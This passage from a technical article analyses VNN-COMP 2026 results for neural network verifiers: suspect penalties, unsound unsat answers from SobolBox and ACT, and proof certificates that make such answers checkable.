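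The bug that corrupted Agate's counterexamples probably explains most of its penalties, but not all. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in nn4sys, but Agate has one penalty there. α,β-CROWN's proofs leave at most 7 properties that could be false on ml4acopf, where Agate has 15 penalties, and at most 13 on cGAN, where Agate has 18. Agate therefore reported counterexamples to at least 14 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Its incomplete reader could be responsible, or its attack may have run the networks slightly differently from the reference software.

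At least 58 of NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP must concern false properties. The benchmark has 418 true properties, and NeuralSAT proved 390 of them, so at most 28 penalties can concern true ones.

These could still be faulty counterexamples, and the change of rules makes this plausible. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 with what appears to be the same code. If its attack tends to return inputs slightly outside their ranges, those inputs would have passed with a tolerance but failed under the exact limits of 2026. The organisers have published every tool's result files, so anyone can separate the false proofs from the faulty counterexamples.

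### Points without a proof

SobolBox received points for 204 unsat answers that are unsound by its developer's own account. Comparing them with other tools' results shows how often they were right:

| Benchmark | Unsat answers from SobolBox | Also proved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 115 | 115 |
| LinearizeNN | 59 | 59 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 20 | 20 |
| cGAN | 9 | at least 8 |
| Collins-RUL-CNN | 1 | 1 |

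At least 203 of the 204 answers were therefore correct, assuming α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct. But SobolBox also received two penalties on false cGAN properties, and the same reasoning may well have failed there. A thorough search is often right about small networks, but the user can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

ACT's 200 unsat answers on vit_2023 are harder to judge. Nothing in the 2026 report shows that any of them is wrong. All the properties may well be true, given how the proposers selected the images. ACT's checks on its own bounds should also expose some errors.

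However, ACT was not an especially strong prover on other benchmarks. It proved 35 properties on CIFAR-100, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and only 2 of the 25 that the best tools proved on CORA's benchmark. It would be surprising, though not impossible, for it to prove 77 more transformer properties than α,β-CROWN.

ACT's results on the distribution-shift benchmark add to the doubt. ACT proved all 64 true properties there but received penalties on seven of the eight false ones. It could have got these results by reporting almost every property as proved, or by submitting seven faulty counterexamples. The distribution-shift benchmark includes sigmoids, and vit_2023 includes softmax. A mistake in how ACT bounds functions other than ReLU could therefore affect both benchmarks, but this is only a hypothesis, and vit_2023 has no known counterexamples that could expose such a mistake.

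A second verifier is a reasonable check on an unsat answer, provided that the two tools do not have too much in common. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both use the auto_LiRPA library, so a bug in that library could make both give the same wrong answer. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT are a better pair because they come from different groups and bound the outputs differently.

### Proof certificates

A *proof certificate* would make an unsat answer about as easy to check as a sat answer. The verifier outputs a proof that no counterexample exists, and a separate, much simpler program checks it. The checker does not have to search, so it can be short enough for people to inspect or even prove correct.

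Property A (y ≤ 2.5) has a certificate that fits in a table. It uses the same neuron splits as before and lists, for each part, the input limits to add up and the weight of each:

| Part | y is at most | Weighted input limits | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neuron 1 off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| both on | 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

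The checker confirms that the three parts cover every case and that each sum is correct. It must also check the expressions in the second column. The expression for "neuron 1 off" uses the upper line for neuron 2, which depends on z₂ lying between −2 and 2, so the certificate must justify those bounds too.

The checker can calculate with exact fractions, so if rounding leads the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the checker will find an error in the arithmetic and reject the certificate.

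Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). In their tests on ACAS Xu, Marabou produced a proof in almost all cases, and they describe the overhead as minimal. Marabou's solver already works with linear constraints and can derive the weights from its own calculations. With the separately verified checker by Desmartin and colleagues, users don't need to trust Marabou's code.

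Certificates become large when a proof needs many splits, because each part needs its own argument. On one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN averaged more than 200,000 branches per question. A certificate would have to cover every part that β-CROWN closed and, for each one, include weights for the constraints of the whole network.

In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2026) define a proof format that records only the tree of neuron splits. The checker must then show that each final part contains no counterexample. For property A, the proof would list the three parts in the table without any weights. These proofs are smaller and easier for different verifiers to produce, but they take more work to check.

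The checking algorithm was proved correct and tested on 400 problems with 16 networks. It clearly outperformed earlier work on checking such proofs, and existing verifiers could generate the proof trees efficiently. However, a checker that has to solve each part needs its own solver, and if that solver rounds, it can reintroduce rounding errors.

Abstraction needs an extra step. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, divide the certificate into two proofs. One shows that a simpler, abstract network satisfies the property, and the other shows that the abstract network covers everything the original can do. For the small network, the abstraction could be

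y = x₁ + 1 + e, with e between −1 and 1.

Proving that this expression never exceeds 3 takes one line. The rest of the certificate must show that every output of the real network has this form. Existing proof-producing verifiers can handle the abstract network, so the new part is the proof about the abstraction. Elboher and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

Tools such as α,β-CROWN already calculate much of what a certificate needs. A checker could take the slopes α and multipliers β from the GPU and recalculate the bound in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors in α and β might loosen the bound slightly but could not make it false, because every allowed α and β gives a valid bound. The checker would still have to repeat this for every subproblem and every hidden-layer bound, using arithmetic slower than the GPU's 32-bit arithmetic.

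Ladner and colleagues name proofs for unsat answers as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. Requiring them would expose most false unsat answers, including any among ACT's 200, and SobolBox could no longer earn points for unsat. It would not catch errors where the verifier and the checker both misread the property. It also would not resolve the objection of Szász and colleagues, because a certificate in exact arithmetic does not account for the rounding in deployed networks.
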